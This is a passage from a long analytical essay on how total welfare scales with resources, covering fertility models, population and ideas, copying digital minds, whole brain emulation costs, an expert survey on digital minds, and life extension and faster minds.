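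Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed a different model in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth* (1989). Parents care about their own consumption, how many children they have and how well off those children will be. Because the children will care about their own children in the same way, parents behave as though they were planning for the whole line of descendants. But their concern for each descendant falls as the number grows. A generation of N people who each consume c over their lives contributes, before any discounting for distance in time,

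N^(1−ε) × u(c)

to the parents' aims, where ε is between 0 and 1. If K is the cost of raising one more child minus what that child will later earn, valued at the time when the child is grown up, the family's best plan satisfies

(1 − ε) × u(c) = u'(c) × (c + K)

This is nearly the Sidgwick–Meade rule. If ε were zero, the family would weigh an extra descendant as someone maximising total welfare does, with K replacing the negative of the newcomer's contribution to output. A positive ε makes the family prefer fewer, richer descendants.

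The result depends on how the extra resources arrive. Suppose u(c) is the fourth root of c and ε is one half. The condition then reduces to c = K, so each descendant's consumption equals the net cost of having one. If the family inherits a fortune while wages, interest rates and the cost of children stay the same, each descendant's consumption doesn't change. The parents consume more themselves, and the rest of the fortune makes every later generation larger.

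If wages double instead, raising a child becomes more expensive, because it takes a great deal of a parent's time and each hour away from work now means losing twice as much pay. If the full cost of raising a child and the child's future earnings both double, K doubles, and so does each descendant's consumption. The family then has no more descendants than before, and fewer if its inherited wealth hasn't also doubled. Most people's incomes have grown through wages, so this result fits the historical fall in fertility better than Malthus's model does.

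The calculation treats wages as given, which is reasonable for one family, but in a whole economy a larger population may change wages and interest rates. Norms about family size may also matter more than income or costs, in which case extra resources wouldn't affect the number of people.

If population grows to the new ceiling after a large increase in resources, total welfare grows in proportion to resources. If parents respond to rising wages by making their children richer rather than having more of them, or if norms fix the number of births, total welfare grows only logarithmically. No general fact about human beings seems to settle which will happen, since humans have behaved in more than one of these ways.

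### Thinner resources and more ideas

Even if population did grow, people might not have to live on less. A larger population leaves fewer natural resources per person but produces more ideas, and Eden and Kuruc (2024) quantify both effects in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*.

In Eden and Kuruc's model, output depends on labour, machinery, natural resources and the stock of ideas. Doubling the first three doubles output if the stock of ideas stays the same. The amount of natural resources available each year, such as farmland and timber, is fixed, so a larger population has less per person. How much this lowers income per person depends on how much natural resources contribute to output, which Eden and Kuruc measure by the share of income that goes to the owners of those resources. That share is about 3%, so a 1% larger population lowers income per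 person by about 0.03% through this effect.

People add to the stock of ideas, but new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, and some old ones fall out of use. For a population of constant size N, the stock eventually levels off at an amount proportional to N^(λ/β), where λ measures how much extra people speed up discovery and β measures how quickly discovery gets harder. Eden and Kuruc set λ/β at about 0.3, within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 in research on the US economy. At that value, 1% more people raises income per person by about 0.3% through better ideas and lowers it by about 0.03% through fewer natural resources per person, a net gain of about 0.27%.

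The comparison would reverse only if natural resources' share of income rose about tenfold. Eden and Kuruc point out that this share has shown no trend over the past half century, although the world's population doubled and the quantity of machinery grew even faster. If sustainable use required halving natural resources relative to labour and machinery, the share would rise that much only if natural resources were much harder to replace than the historical data suggest.

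The benefit remains under other pessimistic assumptions. If new ideas improved only the use of labour and machinery, it would fall from 0.3% to 0.29%. If people damaged natural resources, a 1% larger population would have to reduce their supply by nearly 10% to cancel the benefit. Eden and Kuruc say this is possible near an ecological tipping point, but they know of no evidence that it normally happens. They leave out the transition away from fossil fuels and assume that the economy eventually uses natural resources sustainably.

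The calculation applies to populations close to historical sizes. Eden and Kuruc say they have little confidence in it for much larger ones, so it would be wrong to extend it to a solar system full of people. The calculation also does not predict population growth. Eden and Kuruc assume that population stabilises at some level and ask whether people would be richer if that level were higher.

In their model, doubling all natural resources would raise output by only about 2% if population, machinery and ideas stayed constant. Natural resources are therefore not what holds down consumption or population in the present economy. The derivation treats R as a stock that people divide among themselves, which fits a distant future where energy or matter is the binding limit much better than it fits the world today.

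### Whether selection could restore growth

Some groups have many more children than others. If their descendants keep having large families, these groups will make up a growing share of humanity and population growth will eventually resume. Thorstad discusses this as an objection to the standard projections.

Suppose 1% of people belong to a group whose women have three children each, other women have 1.6, and two children per woman keep a population constant. The group grows by half every generation and the rest shrinks by a fifth. After seven generations, or roughly two centuries, the total population has fallen to 38% of its original size, but the high-fertility group makes up nearly half of it. By the twelfth generation, the population is larger than at the start and still growing.

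This assumes that no one leaves the group. With three children per couple, each generation is one and a half times as large as the last, so if a third of each generation adopts the habits of the majority, the group stops growing. If more than a third leave, it shrinks. So the argument depends on how reliably children inherit their parents' preference for large families, by culture or by genes, and on whether couples in the group keep having three children.

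Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups will keep having large families, because fertility is falling quickly even in these groups and children only partly adopt their parents' attitudes to family size. He adds that such groups would take many centuries to become a large share of humanity, which leaves time for their norms to change.

These are good reasons not to expect a recovery soon, but they are less convincing over the periods that matter for very large stocks of resources. A population that grows by only 0.1% a year becomes about 22,000 times larger in 10,000 years. Imperfect inheritance slows selection but stops it only if every group loses members faster than it adds them. If selection did bring about a recovery, the likely result would be a return to Malthus's model, with consumption settling at the level where births balance deaths.

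Another suggestion is that technology will make children so much easier to raise that people want more of them. Thorstad replies that washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours haven't had this effect so far. Those inventions reduced the time a child takes, but rising wages made the remaining time more expensive. A technology that removed nearly all of the parents' work would be a better test.

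Even people who want to fill new space need time to do it. Thorstad considers a model by Christian Tarsney in which humans settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. If settlers instead spend a thousand years building up each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, they expand 20 times more slowly. By any given date they reach about 8,000 times fewer stars, because the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of the distance. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of these estimates, partly because their populations might grow very differently.

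## Copying digital minds

A human baby takes nine months of pregnancy and many years to raise. Copying a digital mind takes only as long as copying its software, provided there is hardware to run it on, and the copy has all the original's skills from the start. Raising a child also takes parents' time, so the cost rises with their wages. Copies need hardware and electricity instead, so each one costs about the same as the last until energy or materials become scarce.

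Digital minds are the closest real counterpart to the free population in the derivation. Thirty-three doublings turn one mind into more than 8 billion. A human group that grows by half every generation would need about 1,600 years for the same increase. Copying also depends less on widely shared preferences. A human population shrinks if most couples want one child, but the number of digital minds can grow quickly if a single company or mind wants more copies and can pay for the hardware.

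### Reproductive capacity and cost of living

Shulman and Bostrom list reproductive capacity first among the ways digital minds could get more welfare from resources than humans do. As long as new hardware earns enough to cover the cost of making it, people will have a reason to build more. The number of minds could then grow exponentially, or even faster, until something else limits it.

The second factor is the cost of living. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. Virtual goods also tend to cost less than physical housing and transport, and disease and pollution don't affect software. In their hypothetical example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If digital minds had the same welfare curve as humans but with a zero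 level 120 times lower, their welfare yield would be 120 times higher.

David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that the first item doesn't belong on the list. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare. A large population may have a large total welfare even if none of its members is a super-beneficiary. Mathers adds that large numbers don't show that digital minds as a group get more welfare from each unit of resources than humans do. He allows that the problem may only be a misplaced subsection.

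He is right about the definition, but the ability to add minds can make a group more efficient. Suppose humans and digital minds share the logarithmic curve with a zero level of $1,000, and a fixed number of humans already consume $1 million a year each. Another million dollars a year, spread among them, raises their total welfare by about 1. The same money could support about 368 new digital minds at c*, each with a welfare of 1. The digital minds in this example are no better than humans at using resources, so the difference comes entirely from their ability to grow in number while the human population stays fixed.

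Mathers's complaint about the cost of living is harder to answer. He points out that Shulman and Bostrom call low costs plausible but offer little evidence beyond the expectation that hardware will get cheaper. The cost of a digital mind depends on how much computation it needs, and estimates for the human brain alone vary widely. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites a range of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and puts the world's present computing capacity at 10^21, enough to run 100,000 brains at the low estimate or 1,000 at the high one.

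### Copying until wages equal running costs

Nobody has to aim at the greatest total for copying to take place. Suppose anyone can make copies, the copies compete for work, and their number grows until each earns only its running cost, c_s. If all resources go to supporting them, there are R/c_s copies, and total welfare is

W = R × u(c_s)/c_s

As in the Malthusian model, total welfare is proportional to R but falls short of the maximum unless c_s happens to equal c*. Owners consider whether another copy will cover its own costs, and have no reason to stop at the population size that maximizes total welfare. If c_s is below c*, the population grows past that size. The logarithmic curve gives the following results, where c0 is now the zero level of a digital mind.

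| Running cost c_s | Total welfare as a share of the greatest possible |
|---|---|
| 2.72 × c0 | 100% |
| 2 × c0 | 94% |
| 1.5 × c0 | 73% |
| 1.1 × c0 | 24% |
| c0 | 0 |
| 0.9 × c0 | −32% |
| 0.5 × c0 | −377% |

Any copy that lives below the zero level has negative welfare, whatever the shape of the curve. The sizes of the negative figures mean little, since nobody knows the curve's shape at those levels.

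A human with barely enough to survive is usually hungry and often ill, so subsistence and low welfare tend to go together. This may not be true of digital minds. Suppose a mind's design gives it welfare w each year as long as someone pays its running cost, c_s, and further spending adds nothing. With resources R, copying until wages equal running costs then produces a total welfare of R × w/c_s. Competition would therefore fill the hardware with good lives and reach the greatest possible total if w is positive, but it would fill the hardware with bad lives if w is negative.

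*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) notes that companies and states that create digital minds may lack the sympathy parents normally have for their children. It also warns that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass if employers want such workers. Each copy's consent would be weak protection, because minds that refused bad terms would be copied less.

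Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how wages could fall to the running costs of machine workers. People invest in these workers until the wage just covers the yearly cost of owning the hardware, which is the interest on its price plus the fall in that price over the year. If computer prices halve every two years, wages do too. With figures Hanson considers conservative, the economy grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%, and his equations imply that the number of machine workers more than doubles each year.

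Hanson describes this as a rapid fall in consumption per mind. Consumption does fall in money terms, but if a digital mind mainly needs hardware, the price of what it needs falls as fast as its wage, so its life needn't get worse. Wages in the model are only part of output, a quarter on Hanson's figures, and the rest goes to the owners of capital and other resources. R in the formula above is then that quarter, and the workers' total welfare is still proportional to output if the wage share and the welfare yield stay constant.

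In Restrepo's model, output eventually becomes linear in computing power. Human wages can't rise above the cost of the computation that would replace the worker, although average wages end up higher than before. A digital worker that had to rent its own hardware would have nothing left after paying for it, as in Hanson's model. Economists disagree more about human wages. Trammell and Korinek conclude that they may rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that they could fall too low to keep a human alive if production depends on scarce inputs whose supply can't grow quickly.

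### Deletion and replacement

Competition may also make digital lives very short. When a better version of a mind becomes available, the owner of the hardware can delete the old one and start a fully skilled replacement at once. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make this routine. Many digital minds would then have mature abilities but die very young, even though they could have lived for a long time.

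If only the amount of good life matters, this turnover makes no difference to the total. A computer that runs one mind for a year and a computer that runs 365 minds for a day each produce one year of life. Shulman and Bostrom mention two objections. Dying young may be a serious deprivation for a being that could have lived much longer, and death may be bad in itself, apart from the loss of future life.

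Suppose a year of digital life has a welfare of 1 and each death subtracts 0.01. If the mind on each computer dies and is replaced once a year, the yearly total per computer is 0.99. With 100 replacements a year it is zero, and with daily replacement it is −2.65. Total welfare is proportional to the number of computers in each case, but even a small loss per death can make the total negative if deaths are frequent enough.

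### Whether an exact copy adds welfare

So far, each copy has counted as much as the original. This is easy to accept when copies do different jobs, because they soon have different thoughts and memories. It is less obvious when two computers run the same mind from the same starting point with the same inputs, because everything that happens in one also happens in the other.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication. His ethical argument considers someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no suffering, so the amount of suffering gives no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also add no suffering if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere.

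Bostrom adds that current evidence suggests the universe may well be infinite. If it is, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, and Unification implies that nothing anyone does could create any pain or pleasure. He thinks we should reject a view with that consequence.

Another argument against unification, the view that identical experiences count as one, concerns evidence. In a very large universe, many observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, and a few get 3.1 by mistake. Our reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers would get it if it were correct than if it were not. But if identical experiences count as one, the correct readings amount to about as many distinct experiences as the mistaken ones, and our reading is very weak evidence. Unification also seems odd because it implies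 that your brain could stop producing new experience this evening just because it had entered a state that another brain, in a distant galaxy, was in millions of years ago.

The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found was by Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching parts one at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you started as one of the brains, there was no moment at which you crossed the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter.

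These arguments are good reasons to think that a second run contains a second experience. But the argument from an infinite universe is less helpful to someone who wants to maximise total welfare. If there are already infinitely many happy and unhappy lives, one more copy doesn't increase the total across the whole universe, even on Duplication. To use the total to guide decisions, they have to restrict it to the part of the universe that people can affect, or find another way to compare infinite outcomes.

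Bostrom also suggests that duplication can produce a fractional number of minds. He imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, so that one computer becomes two that run the same program. Before the split, a current blocked in one half could flow through the other. Afterwards each half works independently, and there are two streams of experience. But a very thin sheet might let some signals through at random. Bostrom sees no plausible point at which a second mind would suddenly appear as the insulation improves, so he suggests that the number of minds can lie between one and two. The same reasoning applies to a single computer with unreliable parts that happens to give all the right outputs. It might contain 0.85 of a mind, whose experiences feel no different from those of a whole one.

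If this is right, total welfare depends on how the hardware is designed as well as on how many programs it runs. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively accept the simpler claim that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" experience as one. They also suggest that the quantity of experience might vary with how robustly a system carries out a computation.

In an economy of digital workers, whether identical experiences count separately would have little effect on total welfare. Employers rarely want the same work done twice, so they would give their copies different tasks, and the copies would have different experiences. The question matters more to someone who tries to maximise welfare by running the best possible hour of experience a trillion times. On Unification, which counts exactly identical experiences as one, every run after the first adds nothing, but varying each run slightly would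 restore the full total. The claim that merely similar lives add less and less value would be a much greater obstacle to this plan.

### One person or several

Bostrom leaves open whether one person could have two separate experiences at once, and Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. Total welfare is the same either way if it is the sum of every running copy's welfare in every year. Ten copies that each have a welfare of 1 per year add 10 per year, whether they are ten people or one person living ten lives in parallel.

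Whether a copy is the same person as the original affects what deletion means. Suppose a mind copies itself in the morning and the copy's hardware shuts down in the evening. If the copy was a separate person, that person has died after one day, but if both were the same person, the event is more like forgetting a day. The comparison to forgetting becomes less convincing the longer the two have lived apart. The answer also matters for person-affecting views, on which creating a happy person is not in itself a reason to act. If a copy is a further instance of someone who already exists, copying might count as a benefit to that person.

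Humans who hope to become digital face a similar question. They might gradually replace parts of the brain, or scan the whole brain and load the result into a computer (Chalmers 2014, *Mind Uploading*). Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. Anyone who disagrees will think that scanning creates a digital successor without benefiting the person scanned.

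### Whether humans could be copied

Humans can use this route only if whole brain emulation works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain by reproducing its internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary doesn't qualify. It may imitate the writer well, but it will probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary.

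Researchers have made progress on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain, and models of worms and flies that reproduce some behaviour or brain activity. Simulations have approached the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons. No one has simultaneously recorded every electrical spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons. Most models leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs.

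In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model makes a simulated body walk, turn and groom itself, but it can't form memories because its synapses don't change with experience. A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September. Stanford researchers have since announced plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, a model trained on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

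Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and having people check the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. At the same rate per neuron, checking the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion. AI may remove most of that expense. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, predicts that the physical work of slicing, staining and imaging will become the main limit, and suggests that about 16,000 microscopes could scan one human brain in a year. All these methods destroy the brain, so the original person wouldn't live on alongside the copy.

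The memo estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At 20,000 chips each, all the AI chips that the memo projects for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, one emulation costs $350 million a year, or roughly 9,000 times what the average American consumed in 2006. The prediction that digital minds will have low living costs therefore depends on future hardware and more efficient emulations, or on minds whose designs differ from the human brain.

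According to the memo, human emulation is very unlikely before AI can do most human work, and would probably take at least another year or so after that, even with that AI's help. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation a few decades away. The first minds to multiply by copying will therefore probably not be human in origin.

### What experts expected in 2025

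For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. All 67 gave probabilities or other numerical estimates, and many explained their reasoning. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system that is capable of subjective experience and has at least roughly the welfare capacity (the capacity to benefit or be harmed) of a typical human.

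The median respondent thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of one being created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. Respondents considered brain simulations more likely than machine learning systems to be capable of experience, with medians of 88% and 70%. But they gave machine learning a 50% chance of producing the first digital mind and brain simulation 15%, largely because much more money goes into machine learning.

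Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how many years it would take for digital minds' combined welfare capacity to match that of various numbers of humans.

| Number of humans | Median answer | Mean, excluding "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
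| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The medians imply a billionfold increase in nine years. The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. Most of the increase would presumably come from there being more digital minds. When Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital minds' welfare would, after ten years, belong to individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity, the median answer was 7.5%.

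Respondents expected such fast growth mainly because training a system takes far more computation than running it. A company that can afford to train the first digital mind could therefore run thousands or millions of copies almost immediately. Respondents also mentioned possible limits, such as energy, regulation and a lack of demand for such minds.

One argument in the responses was that a trillion minds, each running at 10^15 operations per second, would need 10^27 operations per second in total. That is a million times the present capacity cited by Restrepo. The argument relied on estimates that each year the computation used to train AI grows 4.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together would give a millionfold gain in just over five years. This is probably too fast for the world's total computing capacity, because training can grow faster than the total stock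 of chips only while it takes up a growing share of that stock.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, and the differences between groups support this. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters.

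The table also shows only how much digital minds could gain or lose, and respondents were much less sure whether they would gain or lose. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), their median forecast for the overall welfare of digital minds after ten years was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About a fifth expected it to be negative. Optimists thought developers might design minds to enjoy their work and that happier minds might be more productive. Pessimists expected developers to optimise for usefulness and neglect welfare, and some feared that training itself would involve intense suffering.

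## Longer lives and faster minds

More people and more copies raise total welfare by adding individuals and do little for anyone who already exists, whereas extra years of life benefit a particular person. If each additional year takes the same resources as the last and is just as good, that person's lifetime welfare grows in proportion to the resources used to extend their life. MacAskill relied on this when he told Mogensen that value might stop being concave even for a fixed population. Whether he was right depends on how many resources extra time requires and whether people keep benefiting from time as they get more of it.

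### Goods or years

Rich countries already give up other goods for longer lives when they pay for health care. The United States spent 5.2% of its resources on health in 1950, 9.4% in 1975 and 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 72.6 and then to 76.9 years. Hall and Jones suggest that richer people spend a larger share on health because they are running out of better things to buy than more years of life. Economists often attribute the rising share to expensive new technology, but Hall and Jones find this incomplete because people don't have to use a treatment once it is invented.

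In their simplest model, a person splits a yearly income between consumption c and health care h. Health care determines life expectancy x, and lifetime welfare is x × u(c). Another dollar for health buys more time but leaves a little less to spend in every year. The best split satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η_h/η_c

where s is the share of income spent on health. The term η_h is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%, and η_c is the percentage by which yearly welfare rises when consumption rises by 1%.

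As people get richer, η_c falls. It is the inverse of v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the average American in 2006, v was 4.87. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% more health spending always lengthens life by 0.05%. The best share of income for that American to spend on health is then about 20%. Doubling consumption raises the best share to only 22% if yearly welfare is logarithmic in consumption, but to 35% if it follows b − 1/c, which has a ceiling.

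Hall and Jones use the curve with a ceiling as their baseline because it fits evidence on saving, asset prices and labour supply. The best health share passes 30% by 2050 in most of their projections, which range from 23% to 45%. With a curve very close to the logarithm, the best share gradually falls, because the returns to medical spending diminish faster than the returns to consumption.

Actual spending has grown more slowly than the baseline projection. The *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, puts US health spending at 18.0% of GDP in 2024. CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* reports CMS projections of 18.7% for 2026 and 20.6% for 2034. At that pace the share would be about 24% in 2050, near the bottom of the range. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because Hall and Jones divide by consumption and government purchases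 instead of GDP. They were also estimating what the country should spend, which may be more than it does spend.

Other evidence is mixed. Some studies find that the value people put on their lives grows about twice as fast as income, as the baseline curve implies. But within the United States, health spending rises much less than proportionally with a person's income. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits people's choices and may hide the effect.

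Their argument also requires medicine to keep extending life. If nobody could live past 100 at any price, health spending would stop rising once people reached that age, and further income would go to goods with diminishing returns.

### When every extra year costs the same

Now suppose that a technology keeps people healthy for as long as they can pay for their upkeep. Someone with lifetime resources R who consumes c a year lives for R/c years, and has a lifetime welfare of

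(R/c) × u(c) = R × u(c)/c

This is the formula for the total welfare of a free population, with years in place of people. The best yearly consumption is again c*, and the greatest lifetime welfare is R × u(c*)/c*.

A person with $16 million and a zero level of $1,000 a year could spend the money over 80 years, at $200,000 a year, for a lifetime welfare of 424. Spending it over 1,000 years, at $16,000 a year, would give 2,773. At the c* of $2,718 a year, the money would last 5,886 years, each with a welfare of 1, for a total of 5,886. Doubling the fortune would raise the welfare of the 80-year life by 13%, but it would double the welfare of the longest life.

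The treatment would presumably cost something. If staying healthy costs a further m a year, lifetime welfare is R × u(c)/(c + m), which is still proportional to R. With m at $10,000, optimal consumption rises to about $8,640 a year, because when each year costs more to add, it is worth spending more to live it well. Maximum lifetime welfare falls by 69%.

The cost of gaining an extra year of life through medicine has not been constant so far. These are some of Hall and Jones's estimates, in 2000 dollars.

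| Age | Cost of saving a life, 1950 | Cost of saving a life, 2000 | Cost per year of life saved, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | $10,000 | $590,000 | $8,000 |
| 50–54 | $70,000 | $1,050,000 | $39,000 |
| 70–74 | $40,000 | $790,000 | $67,000 |
| 80–84 | $40,000 | $750,000 | $125,000 |
| 90–94 | $50,000 | $820,000 | $379,000 |

Across all age groups, the cost of saving a life rose by between 4% and 8% a year, while incomes rose by 2.3%. Among adults past middle age, an extra year of life also costs more the older the patient is. By the same estimates, doubling health spending would cut the death rate from causes other than accidents and homicide by roughly a fifth among the middle-aged, but by only 3% in the oldest group. These estimates may be too pessimistic. They imply a US life expectancy of about 81.5 years in 2050, whereas the late twentieth-century trend would give 85.5.

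So far, average lifespans have grown mainly because more people reach old age. Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, points out that life expectancy has risen greatly while the maximum lifespan appears unchanged, so most people in rich countries now die between 70 and 100. As of 2026, the longest verified human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. A treatment that slowed ageing might not affect that record for decades, but at present nobody can live to 150, however much they spend.

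Even people who didn't age would die in accidents. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models what people alive today could gain from AI far more capable than humans. In the simple versions of the model, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, success reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

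At $2,718 a year, 1,400 years of life cost $3.8 million. Someone with ten times as much money could consume ten times as much each year, but on the logarithmic curve their lifetime welfare would only be 3.3 times as high. If upkeep costs the same each year, one person's welfare is therefore linear in resources only until accidents become the main limit on lifespan. To go further, people would have to make themselves safer, and the cost of each successive halving of a small risk may not stay constant.

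### Faster minds

A digital mind can fit more experience into the same calendar time by running faster. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and that signals can travel much faster in hardware than along nerves. They think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through a thousand years of experience, or subjective years, in each calendar year.

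Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. Pain supports this view, because a prisoner who experiences a thousand years of torment while one year passes outside suffers far more than someone who experiences one year of it.

Shulman and Bostrom, citing Hanson, expect that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware budget, up to speeds well beyond the human level. If each subjective year uses c resources, a mind with r resources per calendar year can live r/c subjective years in that time, and its greatest welfare per calendar year is r × u(c*)/c*. Speed therefore lets one person use a large flow of resources, much as a longer life lets them use a large stock.

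Each further increase in speed takes more resources as hardware approaches its physical limits. Suppose that resource use is proportional to speed up to a thousand times human speed, and grows with the square of speed after that. A mind at the threshold would need a hundred times the resources to run ten times faster. It would do better to stay at the threshold and save any extra resources for later years, if it expects to live that long.

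The risk from outside events, such as fires or wars, depends on calendar time. A mind that runs a thousand times faster therefore has a thousand times as much experience for the same risk.

But the world around a fast mind would seem slow. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a one-second delay on a call would feel like 17 minutes, and a physical experiment that takes a month would feel like 80 years. Such a mind would need company that runs at a similar speed on nearby hardware, and most of its activities would have to be virtual, or its extra time could be empty.

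Because speed benefits a mind that already exists, it matters even on person-affecting views. Humans can't buy it unless they can become digital themselves.

### Whether later years are worth as much

Hall and Jones also consider a more general formula for lifetime welfare,

x^α × u(c)

where α is 1 if welfare is proportional to the length of life and below 1 if a longer life has diminishing returns. If years have a constant price, the greatest lifetime welfare then grows as R to the power α. With α at 0.9, a millionfold increase in resources multiplies it by about 250,000. With α at 0.5, the life is a million times longer but only a thousand times better. It also makes sense to buy fewer, richer years. On the logarithmic curve with a zero level of $1,000, the best yearly consumption rises from $2,718 to $7,389 when α falls from 1 to 0.5.

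We can't infer the value of α from health spending. In the formula for the best health share, α only multiplies η_h, so it changes the level of the share but not whether the share rises with income. The share would rise even if α were close to zero.

One reason to expect diminishing returns is that people tend to do what matters most to them first. Lewis argues that later decades therefore go to less valuable projects, and that the fourth decade of a life adds less than the third. The argument is less convincing for projects that need a lot of time, such as learning a skill that takes decades or watching great-grandchildren grow up.

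A very long life might also become boring. Bernard Williams argued this in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), using the example of a play by Karel Čapek in which an elixir has kept the heroine at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to someone with her character has already happened to her. She could escape the boredom if her character changed, but Williams doubted that she would have the same reason to look forward to a life so unlike her own.

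Lewis, who otherwise argues against life extension, replies that he could stay interested for "at least a couple of millennia". Many pleasures also stay enjoyable when repeated, as long as they don't come too close together. People usually still enjoy sleep, friendship and favourite music after fifty years.

Boredom may also be avoidable. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as one of the mechanisms that evolved to limit pleasure, along with the tolerance people build up to repeated stimuli. Designers could weaken both in a digital mind. They could do the same in humans, but it would probably be harder, and a drastic change might destroy something people value about themselves.

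Removing boredom would restore proportionality if pleasure is what makes a life go well, because a mind that enjoys the same afternoon a million times gains a million afternoons' worth of welfare. If achievement or understanding is what matters, returns would still diminish even though the mind is no longer bored, because it learns nothing new from the millionth afternoon.

Someone who lives for a thousand years may not remain the same person in the way that matters, since they may share few memories, aims or friends with their younger self. If a person has 1% less reason to care about each future year than about the year before it, all the years of an endless life together would count for no more than a hundred years at full weight. From that person's present point of view, extra resources would soon add almost nothing of value.

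Weak connections between distant parts of a life affect what the person should want today, but they don't make the distant years worse for whoever lives them. A year with a welfare of 1 still adds 1 to the total, as it would if a stranger lived it. For total welfare, a very long life with weak connections is like a series of shorter lives, and the total can still grow in proportion to its length. But weak connections do undermine the claim that life extension does something for existing people that creating new people can't.

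Derek Parfit's example in "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life" (1986) challenges the idea that adding up a life's years gives its value. He imagined choosing between a century of ecstasy and a drab eternity, an endless life whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. Every drab day is slightly worth living, so a simple sum must eventually favour eternity. Parfit thought the century would still give him the better life.

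This intuition may be unreliable, because nobody can picture a million years, and people who try probably imagine the boredom that the example rules out. The example also involves a choice that someone with a fixed budget would rarely face. On the logarithmic curve, a century at $1 billion a year has a welfare of about 1,380 and costs $100 billion. The same money could buy about 37 million years at c*, each with a welfare of 1, which is modest but well above the zero level.

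Someone who agrees with Parfit can also refuse to trade quality for time. They might insist on $16,000 a year and use any extra resources for more years at that standard. Their lifetime welfare would be about 47% of the greatest possible sum, but it would double whenever their resources doubled. Parfit's example gives no reason to deny that two centuries of ecstasy are twice as good as one.

### One long life or several short ones

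The resources that would keep one person alive for 700 years could instead support ten people for 70 years each. If every year is equally good and raising new people takes no extra resources, total welfare is the same. Preferring either option requires a reason to care about how years are divided among people.

Many people would rather extend a life than replace it, an intuition Gustav Arrhenius discusses in "Life Extension versus Replacement" (2008). John Broome, as Lewis quotes him, gives the example of a baby who will die unless we save her. He says we think it better to save her, even if her parents would have another child if she died. He is less sure that we would rather give a 100-year-old another century than have a new person live for a hundred years.

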